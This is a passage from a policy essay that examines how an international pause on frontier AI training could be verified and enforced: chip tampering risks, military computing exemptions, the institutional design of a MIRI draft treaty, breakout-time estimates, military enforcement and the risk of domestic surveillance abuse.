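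A saboteur could put a flaw into a chip by slightly altering its transistors, supplying a circuit design that contains a back door or swapping a piece of silicon inside the package. Software updates can't fix these flaws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. *COVERT* (2026) notes that existing methods need a clean chip for comparison, access to the design or the freedom to change it. Commercial chip companies are unlikely to offer a foreign government any of these. A simple chip that both governments designed for the purpose could meet all three conditions, which is a good reason not to build the trusted machine from the newest AI chips.

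Random selection would also help. If a host had altered five of 20 identical devices and inspectors took apart ten chosen at random, they would have less than a 2% chance of missing all five. This assumes that they would recognise the alteration when they saw it. Random selection also fails if the flaw is in a design that both sides believe to be sound.

The fingerprinting paper's device for recording a data centre's outside traffic partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any electronics, gives the host a copy of whatever goes to the inspector. The host can then recalculate the fingerprints and check that nothing else is leaving. The two sides also generate the device's random numbers together, so neither can hide a message in them. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers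 could build a demonstration device in a few months.

This design protects the collection of evidence, but not the later opening of the records. That still requires a secure computer that both sides accept, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Power meters do not remove the need for one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that an inspector can narrow down how much hidden work a reading might conceal by repeating the declared work on other machines, but says that no one can do this today. Repeating the work would also require access to some of the host's secrets.

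### Military and intelligence computing

The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) considers a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible. A pause treaty would not need such a ban, since armies could keep running existing models, but each side would want to know that the other's army was not training new ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that several countries should verify military AI together rather than leave governments to check themselves, but it offers no evidence that armies would agree.

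Exempting military computing altogether would protect all its secrets, but a government could then move any prohibited training run onto a base. Coe and Vaynman note that the Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Other countries could tolerate this because the explosives were useless without enriched uranium, which inspectors were tracking. The deal is a weak precedent for AI because a military data centre could contain everything needed to train a model.

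A capped exemption would let each government keep an agreed number of chips whose work nobody inspects. Inspectors would count the chips as they entered and left a guarded perimeter. The other side would have to assume that all the exempt chips were training a prohibited model, so the size of the cap is critical. One H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year.

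| Exempt H100s | Operations in a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10^24 | The MIRI draft's ceiling |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 13 times the ceiling |
| 8,000 | 10^26 | Close to the largest known runs at the start of 2026 |
| 40,000 | 5 × 10^26 | A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra |

An exemption for 80 chips would therefore defeat the draft's ceiling within a year. If the parties cared only about preventing runs above 10^26 operations, each could keep about 8,000 exempt chips, or 0.04% of the world's estimated 20.2 million. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut that number to about 2,600 after one year, 900 after two and 300 after three to keep the same capability out of reach. Any chips a side hid would also count toward its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection possible at 10,000 H100s, which is already more than the whole allowance.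 They add that this figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study.

The remaining option is to inspect military sites on special terms. Inspectors would count the chips, seal the cables and confirm that the chips were in groups joined only by slow links, each too small for a large training run. They would not read code or learn what the computers were for. If they had doubts, the host's security-cleared staff could run an agreed test on a trusted machine and hand over a yes-or-no result. A rival would still learn the site's location and rough size, and a patient cheat could still train a smaller model within one group.

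The best compromise would probably be to put most military computing under special terms, with a very small exemption for the most secret work. Governments could make this compromise easier to accept by moving military work out of commercial data centres before inspections began. Fewer secrets would then be "colocated", in Coe and Vaynman's terms, with the chips that inspectors most need to see. But this would also concentrate military work in a few buildings that a rival could target.

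### Missiles, fermenters and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. It compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are large and fixed like silos, but one cluster may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies on the same day.

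In one way, computing is easier to inspect discreetly than missiles, because a machine can repeat a calculation and report whether the result matches without showing anyone the data. But the code and data that would prove compliance are often the host's most valuable secrets. A missile inspector can count covered objects without learning how a warhead works, whereas checking a training method requires examining the method itself, even if only a machine does so.

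Specialists disagree about whether technology can resolve this. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, and think states could eventually have confidence in verification that protects their secrets. Daley considers it conjecture that such methods would withstand a hostile state. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by people who test security devices for weaknesses, warns that treaty equipment can look reassuring without stopping a serious adversary, and says this already happens in nuclear safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten add that legal, commercial or sovereignty objections may block an agreement before technical limits do.

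Where verification technology is immature, Scher and Thiergart mainly propose giving inspectors more access. That works only if the host considers the access safe, and nobody knows how much Washington or Beijing would accept. Joint trials, in which each side's experts try to defeat the devices and steal information through them, could narrow the technical disagreement. Daley points out that scientists spent two decades testing ideas for the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban, and doubts that AI negotiators would have that long.

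## Who decides, who inspects and who enforces

Inspectors can collect evidence, but governments have to agree on where inspectors may go, whether the evidence proves a violation and how to respond if it does. Treaties usually divide this work among a political council, a technical secretariat, a team of inspectors, a procedure for disputes and an authority in each member state. The MIRI draft provides for all of these, but it leaves almost every final decision to two governments.

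### The bodies in the MIRI draft

The Executive Council begins with only the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body. It can make new decisions only if both members agree, and either member can veto the technical body's actions. The Council may invite other countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand, and they leave the choice of new members to negotiation.

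The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of a secretariat. A director-general runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. Its divisions track chips, check how operators use them, classify research, test new models and collect the intelligence that governments choose to share. If the body decides it cannot properly check a site, the operator must switch off the AI hardware there, and inspectors or monitoring equipment confirm that it stays off.

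The draft's technical body coordinates inspections, but there is no single corps of international inspectors. American and Chinese officials approve the larger training runs in person, and both countries also run their own verification programmes. For a challenge inspection, the accuser and the host must both accept the team.

Only the Council's members pay for all this, in shares they set themselves, and the draft gives no total. If every site needs one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, and filling one post around the clock takes about five people, each site needs ten inspectors. At $200,000 a year each, inspectors alone would cost $1 billion a year for 500 sites and $10 billion for 5,000. The draft allows the technical body to reduce the cost by requiring countries to move their chips into fewer buildings. The body could also rely more on equipment, as the IAEA does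 with its 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Each country also needs a domestic authority that can register chips, supervise researchers and punish violations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has a body with clear authority over the risks of frontier AI. An American executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake. Until each government chooses a lead authority, the technical body would not know who could give a final answer to an urgent question.

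The Executive Council also rules on disputes. This could work when the accused is a third country, but if the United States accuses China, those two countries are the only judges. Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause between the two countries, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that even with good monitoring hardware, each side must still trust the rules of evidence and the people who settle disputes.

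### Four possible arrangements

The table compares the MIRI draft with three alternatives.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Resistance to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Days if both Council members agree, no limit if they don't | Low, since two governments choose and pay the director-general | Weak outside the two countries | None against the United States or China, strong against everyone else |
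| IAEA-style agency | Often months or years | Fairly high | High, because many states have a say | Good for findings, poor for enforcement |
| UN Security Council | Days if the permanent members agree | Low | Strong in law, but many states resent the veto | None against five states and their allies |
| Mutual inspection by two powers | Days for an agreed visit | None | Only between the two | No council can block a visit, but the host can |

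Scher and colleagues say they modelled their Executive Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors. But that board has 35 members and can find a state in breach by majority vote, while their council has two members, each with a veto. The IAEA is weak at enforcing its findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the agency cannot compel a state to act, and that Security Council politics limit its independence.

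Some critics doubt that the IAEA model suits AI at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, lists several of their reasons: AI changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies play a leading role, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that most assessments consider the IAEA very successful at monitoring and at building agreement on safeguards. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can be good at finding violations without being able to stop them.

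According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), there was no political support for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

Unlike a treaty body, the Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, even against states outside the treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. The Council would therefore be most useful against a country that has neither a veto nor an ally with one.

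Mutual inspection avoids this problem because neither side needs anyone's permission to make a visit within its quota. But no outside judge settles disagreements between the two sides, and other countries have to take the results on trust. The host can also refuse entry, as Russia did in 2022.

None of these arrangements lets outsiders force the United States or China to comply, but a mixture of them would still improve on the draft. The two powers could inspect each other under a fixed quota, and an agency with a wider board could publish its findings without either's approval. Each government would then decide how to respond. Publishing a finding would not stop a violation, but the accused government could no longer use a veto to keep the finding from other countries.

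### States without a vote

Under the draft, the Executive Council can amend the treaty whenever its members agree. Other parties can suggest amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. A country that joins could therefore later be bound by stricter rules that it never approved.

A country that stayed out of the treaty would also be constrained. Members would generally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and the draft permits force against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, who tries to build superintelligence. A government in India or Brazil could reasonably object that two countries had built the most powerful AI systems, frozen everyone else's development and kept the right to change the terms. India has long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for a similar reason.

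Countries in the chip supply chain have a different complaint. The Netherlands would need American and Chinese consent to export its lithography machines but would have no vote on the policy. Friedman argues that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues, although they are central to the problem. These countries have more bargaining power than most because the pause depends on their factories.

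Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer members can act faster and that the United States and China will have the most influence anyway. They expect other countries to join as they come to understand the danger. Countries that joined could buy chips and run existing models under supervision, and might also receive security benefits. Those that still refused could face sanctions.

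Negotiators could also guarantee poorer countries a supply of computing at a fixed price, recruit inspectors from every region and give some Council seats to elected members. The most valuable offer would be a vote on decisions that can wait, such as amendments, the budget and the choice of director-general. A smaller group could still handle emergencies. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, so these concessions might also improve compliance.

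### From a satellite image to a finding

Suppose a secret training run has just begun in an unregistered building in a member country that isn't on the Council. A satellite photographs cooling towers that suggest the building holds about 10,000 H100s. The table shows how the draft's procedure would handle the case. The draft sets deadlines for only two of the steps, so the other durations are invented.

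| Step | Deadline in the draft | Time taken | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts check the signal and their government raises a concern | None | 30 days | 30 |
| The host explains | 5 days, after acknowledging the concern within 36 hours | 5 days | 35 |
| The Council approves a challenge inspection | None | 7 days | 42 |
| The host opens the site | 24 hours | 1 day | 43 |
| Inspectors examine it | None | 4 days | 47 |
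| The technical body reports and the Council rules | None | 13 days | 60 |

The host has five days to explain itself, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might say that the building is a weather centre and offer purchase records as proof. If the inspection goes ahead, inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, read the power logs and look for saved copies of a model.

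If inspectors found that the chips at an undeclared site had run only weather simulations, the host would have broken the registration rule and could fix this by declaring the site. A half-trained language model would be much more serious. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without approval is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. This avoids an argument over motives that the 1946 consultants thought would defeat nuclear inspectors. But it puts a university that exceeds a limit by miscounting its operations in the same legal category as a secret military programme, so the Council would need to base its response on the facts of each case.

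If the building were in China or the United States, the procedure could end after the host's explanation, because the host could block the inspection. The accuser could appeal to the Security Council, but the host has a veto there too. The accuser could also act alone, because the draft lets any party with "credible evidence" take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, without the Executive Council's approval. Allowing a country to attack a building it has no right to inspect is one of the draft's most dangerous flaws, and a quota of inspections that needed no approval would largely fix it.

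### How long a breakout takes

Whether 60 days is fast enough depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability. Nobody knows how much training that would take. A run of 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest known runs at the start of 2026, is a useful test case. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete it. The last column of the table assumes algorithmic efficiency has tripled after a year.

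| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to match that 10^26 run a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 97 days |
| 40,000 | 18 hours | 73 days | 24 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 days |

In the example above, the Council would reach its finding when the 10,000-chip run was about a fifth complete, leaving more than seven months for a response. With 40,000 chips, the run would be about four-fifths complete by then. With 100,000, it would finish the day before anyone raised a concern.

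A site with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide, so a government that wanted to train at that speed would more likely use a declared site and expel the inspectors. Other countries would know within hours, and almost all the delay in responding would come from deciding what to do. The run would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations on the first day. If the host took its full five days to explain, the run would have reached 1.7 × 10^25 operations by then. If the host's rivals needed another week to choose a response, they would have 17 days left to carry it out.

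The 29 days are only a rough guide. A host could finish sooner by testing its code in advance on small clusters, or by starting from a strong existing model instead of training a new one. It could also take longer, because large runs often suffer faults and the dangerous level may be higher than 10^26. A run of 5 × 10^26, the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months.

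Treaty designers can lengthen breakout time before a crisis begins. If a site has only slow links between small groups of chips, the host would have to rewire it before starting a large run. If chips needed a new licence every week, an expelled inspectorate could let the licences lapse, and the run would stop after at most a quarter of the 10^26 operations. Weekly licensing would need hardware that the host could not defeat, and no such hardware exists yet.

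Scher and colleagues also mention keeping important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty. The owner would then need new chips and a data centre to house them. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories that make them would cause a much longer delay, perhaps a decade or more by Scher and colleagues' estimate, but at a far higher cost.

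A fixed deadline for detection would also become outdated, because the time a violator needs to catch up with a paused rival shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 over the first year of the pause. If inspectors took ten months to find a violation that began at that point, they would meet the original deadline, but the violator would already have had time to catch up.

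A modest chance of detection can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most either government would pay for. If a single success could be catastrophic, monitoring that only just deters a rational government is not enough.

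### What happens to a violator

The mildest responses in the draft are extra monitoring and tighter limits on a country's AI work. The Executive Council can also require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Under the draft, governments are expected to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. In Persuasion, Miotti proposed a shorter list: export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

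Losing access to new chips would hurt any country that imports them, but its existing chips could keep working for years. A ban on sales would therefore help against a slow build-up but do little against a 29-day run. Chips with built-in controls would allow a much faster response. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that the chips need to work, or having them deactivate themselves after a set number of operations.

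Sanctions also take time and depend on other large economies taking part. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons under UN sanctions. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties under an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that a good reputation matters most to countries that expect to keep trading with one another.

The other side can also respond without a council, by starting to train again. Gan treats this as the main deterrent because it is credible. In his example, a government that knows its rival is cheating values returning to the race at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6. In the expulsion case, a rival with an equally large site could be only a couple of weeks behind. But resuming training ends the pause and brings back the danger that the treaty was supposed to prevent. It also requires both sides to keep enough chips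 for a race, which shortens breakout time for both.

The next step up is sabotage, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to destroy many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and no war followed. A cyberattack on a data centre might delay the operator by a few weeks, but the operator could restart from a saved copy of the model. It might also disrupt hospitals or banks that used the same building.

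### Could the threat of force cause a war?

Critics of military enforcement argue that a treaty threatening air strikes could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent. A government might bomb a harmless site because of bad intelligence, and one that expected to be bombed might disperse its chips, hide them or strike first. The danger is greatest between nuclear powers, which include the countries most able to break an AI pause.

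*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat could instead keep the peace. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power avoids destabilising AI projects because it expects rivals to sabotage them. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence, where fear of retaliation may have discouraged both sides from escalating. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for stating the threat openly, because a government that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid doing it.

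One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a training run, unlike a nuclear attack, can look much like ordinary activity, in this case ordinary computing, so governments could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that governments must believe the threat is real, and expects any such deterrence to be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will undermine it. But it argues that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and it does not claim to know which risk is greater.

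Past strikes give a practical reason for caution, because they did some damage but left the attackers knowing less about what remained. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed inspectors, and no inspectors worked there again until 2002. The strikes on Iran in 2025 also led to inspectors losing access. Losing this knowledge could matter even more with AI, because a copy of the model might survive on a few drives elsewhere.

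The draft includes limits on the use of force. An attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and stop when the threat has ended, and it may not seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear power under attack would probably not honour that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

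The Executive Council reviews each attack only afterwards and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A better rule would require an independent technical finding before any attack, unless the delay would clearly make the response useless. Even then, threats of force would be more believable against a small country than against either Council member. Between the United States and China, the treaty would have to rely mainly on early detection, long breakout times and the prospect that the other side would resume training.

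### How the institutions could fail

Deadlock is the most likely failure because it is almost part of the draft's design. Many councils ask an accused member not to vote, but in a council of two that would leave the accuser to decide alone. A council of seven could exclude both the accuser and the accused from the vote and let the other five decide by majority. If the United States and China would not accept that, they could at least agree that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A growing backlog of undecided inspection requests would be an early sign of deadlock.

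*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that companies could capture an AI agency. Few people understand frontier training, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies the agency would inspect. A company could also gain a great deal by getting its own methods onto the list of approved training techniques and keeping a competitor's off. The technical body could require staff to wait two years before joining a company they had inspected, and publish its reasons for each exception it grants.

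Governments can capture an agency too. A director-general who wants a second term has to please both the United States and China, so a single, longer term would be safer.

Underfunding is a particular risk when only two governments pay. If they split the cost equally, either could remove half the budget by withholding its share. The technical body would then have to either switch off the sites it could not inspect, which would anger their owners, or let those sites run unchecked. A levy on new chips would be a more secure source of funding. A charge of $300 per H100-equivalent, about 1% of the 2025 price of an H100, would raise about $1 billion on sales of 3.3 million.

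Selective enforcement would do the most damage to the treaty's reputation. NIPP (2026) argues that China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. Other countries could make a similar complaint about the United States, which left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. If the Council punished a small country for hiding 1,000 chips but accepted an American or Chinese explanation for 10,000, other members would have little reason to keep reporting their own chips. The technical body could make such bias easier to spot by publishing, for each country, how many concerns other parties raised, how many inspections the Council approved and what happened after each finding.

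## Keeping domestic enforcement from becoming political control

A government that joined a pause treaty would have to enforce it on its own companies, universities and citizens. Foreign inspectors can ask to see a data centre, but only the host state can order the owner to open it, demand records from a cloud company or prosecute someone for hiding chips. Officials could also turn those powers on journalists, opposition parties or their friends' business rivals. The table lists five powers that a state would need, with a safeguard for each and a sign that outsiders could look for.

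| Power | Treaty purpose | Possible abuse | Safeguard | Visible sign of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Account for every large cluster | Find and seize computers that critics own | Register only clusters above a fixed size, and bar other agencies from the list | Police use the register in unrelated cases |
| Searching premises | Find hidden chips | Raid a newspaper and copy its files | A warrant that names the place and the items | Searches of one group rarely find chips |
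| Reading computing records | Confirm that the work was legal | Read customers' conversations with AI models | Machines check samples and report only the result | Officials ask for records by customer name |
| Licensing training | Keep runs within the limits | Favour friendly companies, or block models that criticise the government | Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal | Approvals follow donations or political loyalty |
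| Questioning researchers | Detect secret projects | Intimidate critics or stop them from leaving the country | A fixed list of topics, a lawyer and a written record | Questions about politics, or travel bans without charges |

A pattern of failed searches is stronger evidence of political targeting than a single failed search, because honest officials who act on imperfect evidence will often find nothing. If, for example, searches of businesses in general turn up undeclared chips 30% of the time, but searches of businesses whose owners support the opposition do so only 3% of the time, officials are probably searching opposition supporters on much weaker suspicion. Outsiders can make this comparison only if someone independent has a record of whom officials searched and what they found.

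### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government already has considerable power over AI without a treaty. In May 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, to more companies. Anthropic complied, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* questions whether the White House had any legal authority to do this. Mowshowitz also cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thinks informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections.

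On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

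The government's letter gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders had little information to check it against. In *What Washington must do*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the White House's first public explanation did not make clear what the problem was or how serious it was.

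Two weeks later the Commerce Department let around 100 organisations, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Berker, 2026, *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had criticised the partial release, saying nobody knew how the government had picked the organisations (Nairametrics, 2026, *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had no objection to safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

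Marcus pointed out that the June order helped OpenAI, whose president is a large donor to Trump. He offered no proof that this was the motive, but the government had published no criteria for its decision, so it could not easily disprove the suspicion. A licensing office under a pause treaty would routinely make such decisions, often about companies with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

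This case is only partial evidence about a pause, because the government restricted the use of finished models rather than training, did not search anyone's home or office, and reversed the order within three weeks. But officials took two leading models away from every customer and then chose who could have one of them back, using powers that Congress had granted for controlling exports.

### How a pause could strengthen authoritarian rule

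The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for extreme surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, he wrote, but one day somebody might invent a technology that lets a few people destroy civilisation using materials anyone can get. His example is a nuclear bomb that people could make at home. He argued that enough people would want to use such a technology that civilisation could survive only if governments stopped nearly every attempt, which might require watching everyone all the time. He imagined each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software alerted officers to suspicious behaviour.

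Bostrom did not claim that such a technology exists, but a method for training a dangerous AI model on a home computer would fit his description closely. He also warned that a despotic government could abuse the tags. The philosopher Émile P. Torres has cited the surveillance proposal as an example of the extreme measures people may accept once they put humanity's long-term survival above everything else. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already warned that attempts to prevent other global disasters could make a lasting totalitarian state more likely. On this view, the people running the surveillance are also a catastrophic risk, and they could always use Bostrom's argument to justify continuing it.

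Opponents of a pause can also point out that surveillance often outlives its justification. James Ball, a journalist who helped report Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass data collection by the US National Security Agency (NSA), discusses the programme in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026). He writes that the agency struggled to find successes to present to Congress, and that after spending billions of dollars it could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. After some initial outrage, people largely got used to the surveillance. For years it was also less dangerous than it sounded, because the agency could not analyse so much data in real time. Ball argues that existing AI models have removed that limit. A pause would leave those models running, so the officials enforcing it would have much better tools for reading records than the NSA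 had in 2013.

Governments might also keep the strongest models for themselves. In Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Any government would want exclusive use of such a model. In a race, that advantage might last only months, because competitors would soon train something as good. In a pause, nobody could legally train a competitor, so a government that restricted public access to the best existing model could stay ahead of its own citizens, courts and journalists for as long as the treaty lasted. Companies would have some leverage, at least at first. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid a supply chain dispute with Anthropic (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). But a government with emergency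 powers could probably take a copy of the model.

An authoritarian government would also gain foreign approval. It could track scientists, register computers and read company records because a treaty required it to, and democracies that did the same would be in a weak position to complain. Other parties to the treaty might supply the equipment and training, since they would want the government's enforcement to work.

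Several recent sceptics share parts of this worry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether even a milder slowdown would do more good than harm. They want governments to prepare for one without creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Many of their proposals would instead give the public more information about how far AI companies have automated their own research.

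Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, thinks governments should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI development, but his greatest concern about doing so is that it could concentrate power. Supporters of a pause will find this concern harder to dismiss coming from him than from a critic who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary.

### Watching buildings and watching people

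Supporters reply that oversight under a treaty would mostly cover a few large industrial sites. Miotti compares making advanced AI to making nuclear weapons, since both processes are large and traceable. This is consistent with chip estimates as long as the treaty covers only sites with a large number of chips. If each of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips counts as one H100, at most about 2,000 sites can hold 10,000 or more. Their owners are mainly large companies and governments, which already deal with tax inspectors, safety rules and planning officials, so counting their chips would hardly affect ordinary people.

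The number of sites could rise quickly if the parties lowered the limit. Up to 20,000 sites could hold 1,000 chips each, and up to 1.2 million could hold more than 16, the MIRI draft's threshold for registration. The true numbers would be much lower because large data centres hold much of the supply, but the draft's rules would still reach many universities and ordinary businesses. If the parties lowered the limit every year to match a tripling of efficiency, the rules would reach single data-centre chips in the third year and, later, gaming computers, which many millions of people own.

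Monitoring that many people would also fail as enforcement, because almost every alarm would be false. Suppose 100 million people own a powerful enough computer, 100 of them are training a prohibited model, and the monitoring software judges 99% of people correctly. It would flag 99 violators and about a million innocent owners. Police would find a violator in roughly one of every 10,000 flagged homes they searched, and could use an alarm as an excuse to enter any of the others. At 2,000 data centres, the same error rate would produce about 20 false alarms, which inspectors could check in a few weeks.

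Miotti warns that within a few years building superintelligence may take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, and he gives this as a reason to act sooner. An early treaty would start with fewer people to watch, but keeping that number low would also require restrictions on research, which involve watching people from the start.

For that reason, the comparison with industrial sites applies to only half of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing and tracking researchers. Carlsmith thinks high confidence that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance he calls "extremely scary", even if AI tools protected some privacy. He considers it much worse than the checks on chips. He guesses that a large coalition could rely mainly on those checks for at least a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but he sees secret research as a serious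 and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.

A government can enforce a high compute limit for a few years without much new surveillance of individuals, but it cannot honestly promise the same for a limit that keeps falling or for a broad ban on research.

### Would a race concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that continuing the AI race is more dangerous. Whoever built a superintelligence that did what they wanted might gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge. On the present course, Scher and colleagues expect perhaps one to ten people to control it, probably at a private company and with little public oversight.

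This reply assumes that superintelligence may arrive soon and that somebody could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, a pause expands state power now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen, or that ordinary competition law might handle. As for control, Scher and colleagues do not expect today's methods to produce a superintelligence that anyone can control. If they are right, the race would end in disaster even for the winner, which would be a strong reason for a pause but would have little to do with dictatorship.

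The risk also depends on the form of the pause. Carlsmith worries less about a national regulator that can approve or stop AI projects without owning any AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them, and several manufacturers still compete. He is much more worried about plans that merge all advanced development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance to make everyone else stop. He adds that it is hard to keep the regulator separate from the developers between rival states, because no neutral third party exists.

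By that test, the MIRI draft is better than a single world project but worse than ordinary regulation. Private companies could keep their data centres and compete to sell access to existing models. But two governments would decide what anyone in the world may train, and both would have armies and intelligence services using AI. A pause would reduce the danger from a future system while making those already in power harder to displace. Supporters can reasonably think this is a good trade, but it will be one only if they limit the enforcers' powers in advance.

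That limit should also cover the government's own use of AI. If the police or the army may use a model that the public cannot, the law could require officials to report this to the legislature and to give courts and independent auditors access to an equally capable model. The government's use should be supervised even if the model is too dangerous to release to the public, as Mythos arguably was.

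### When an inspector needs a warrant

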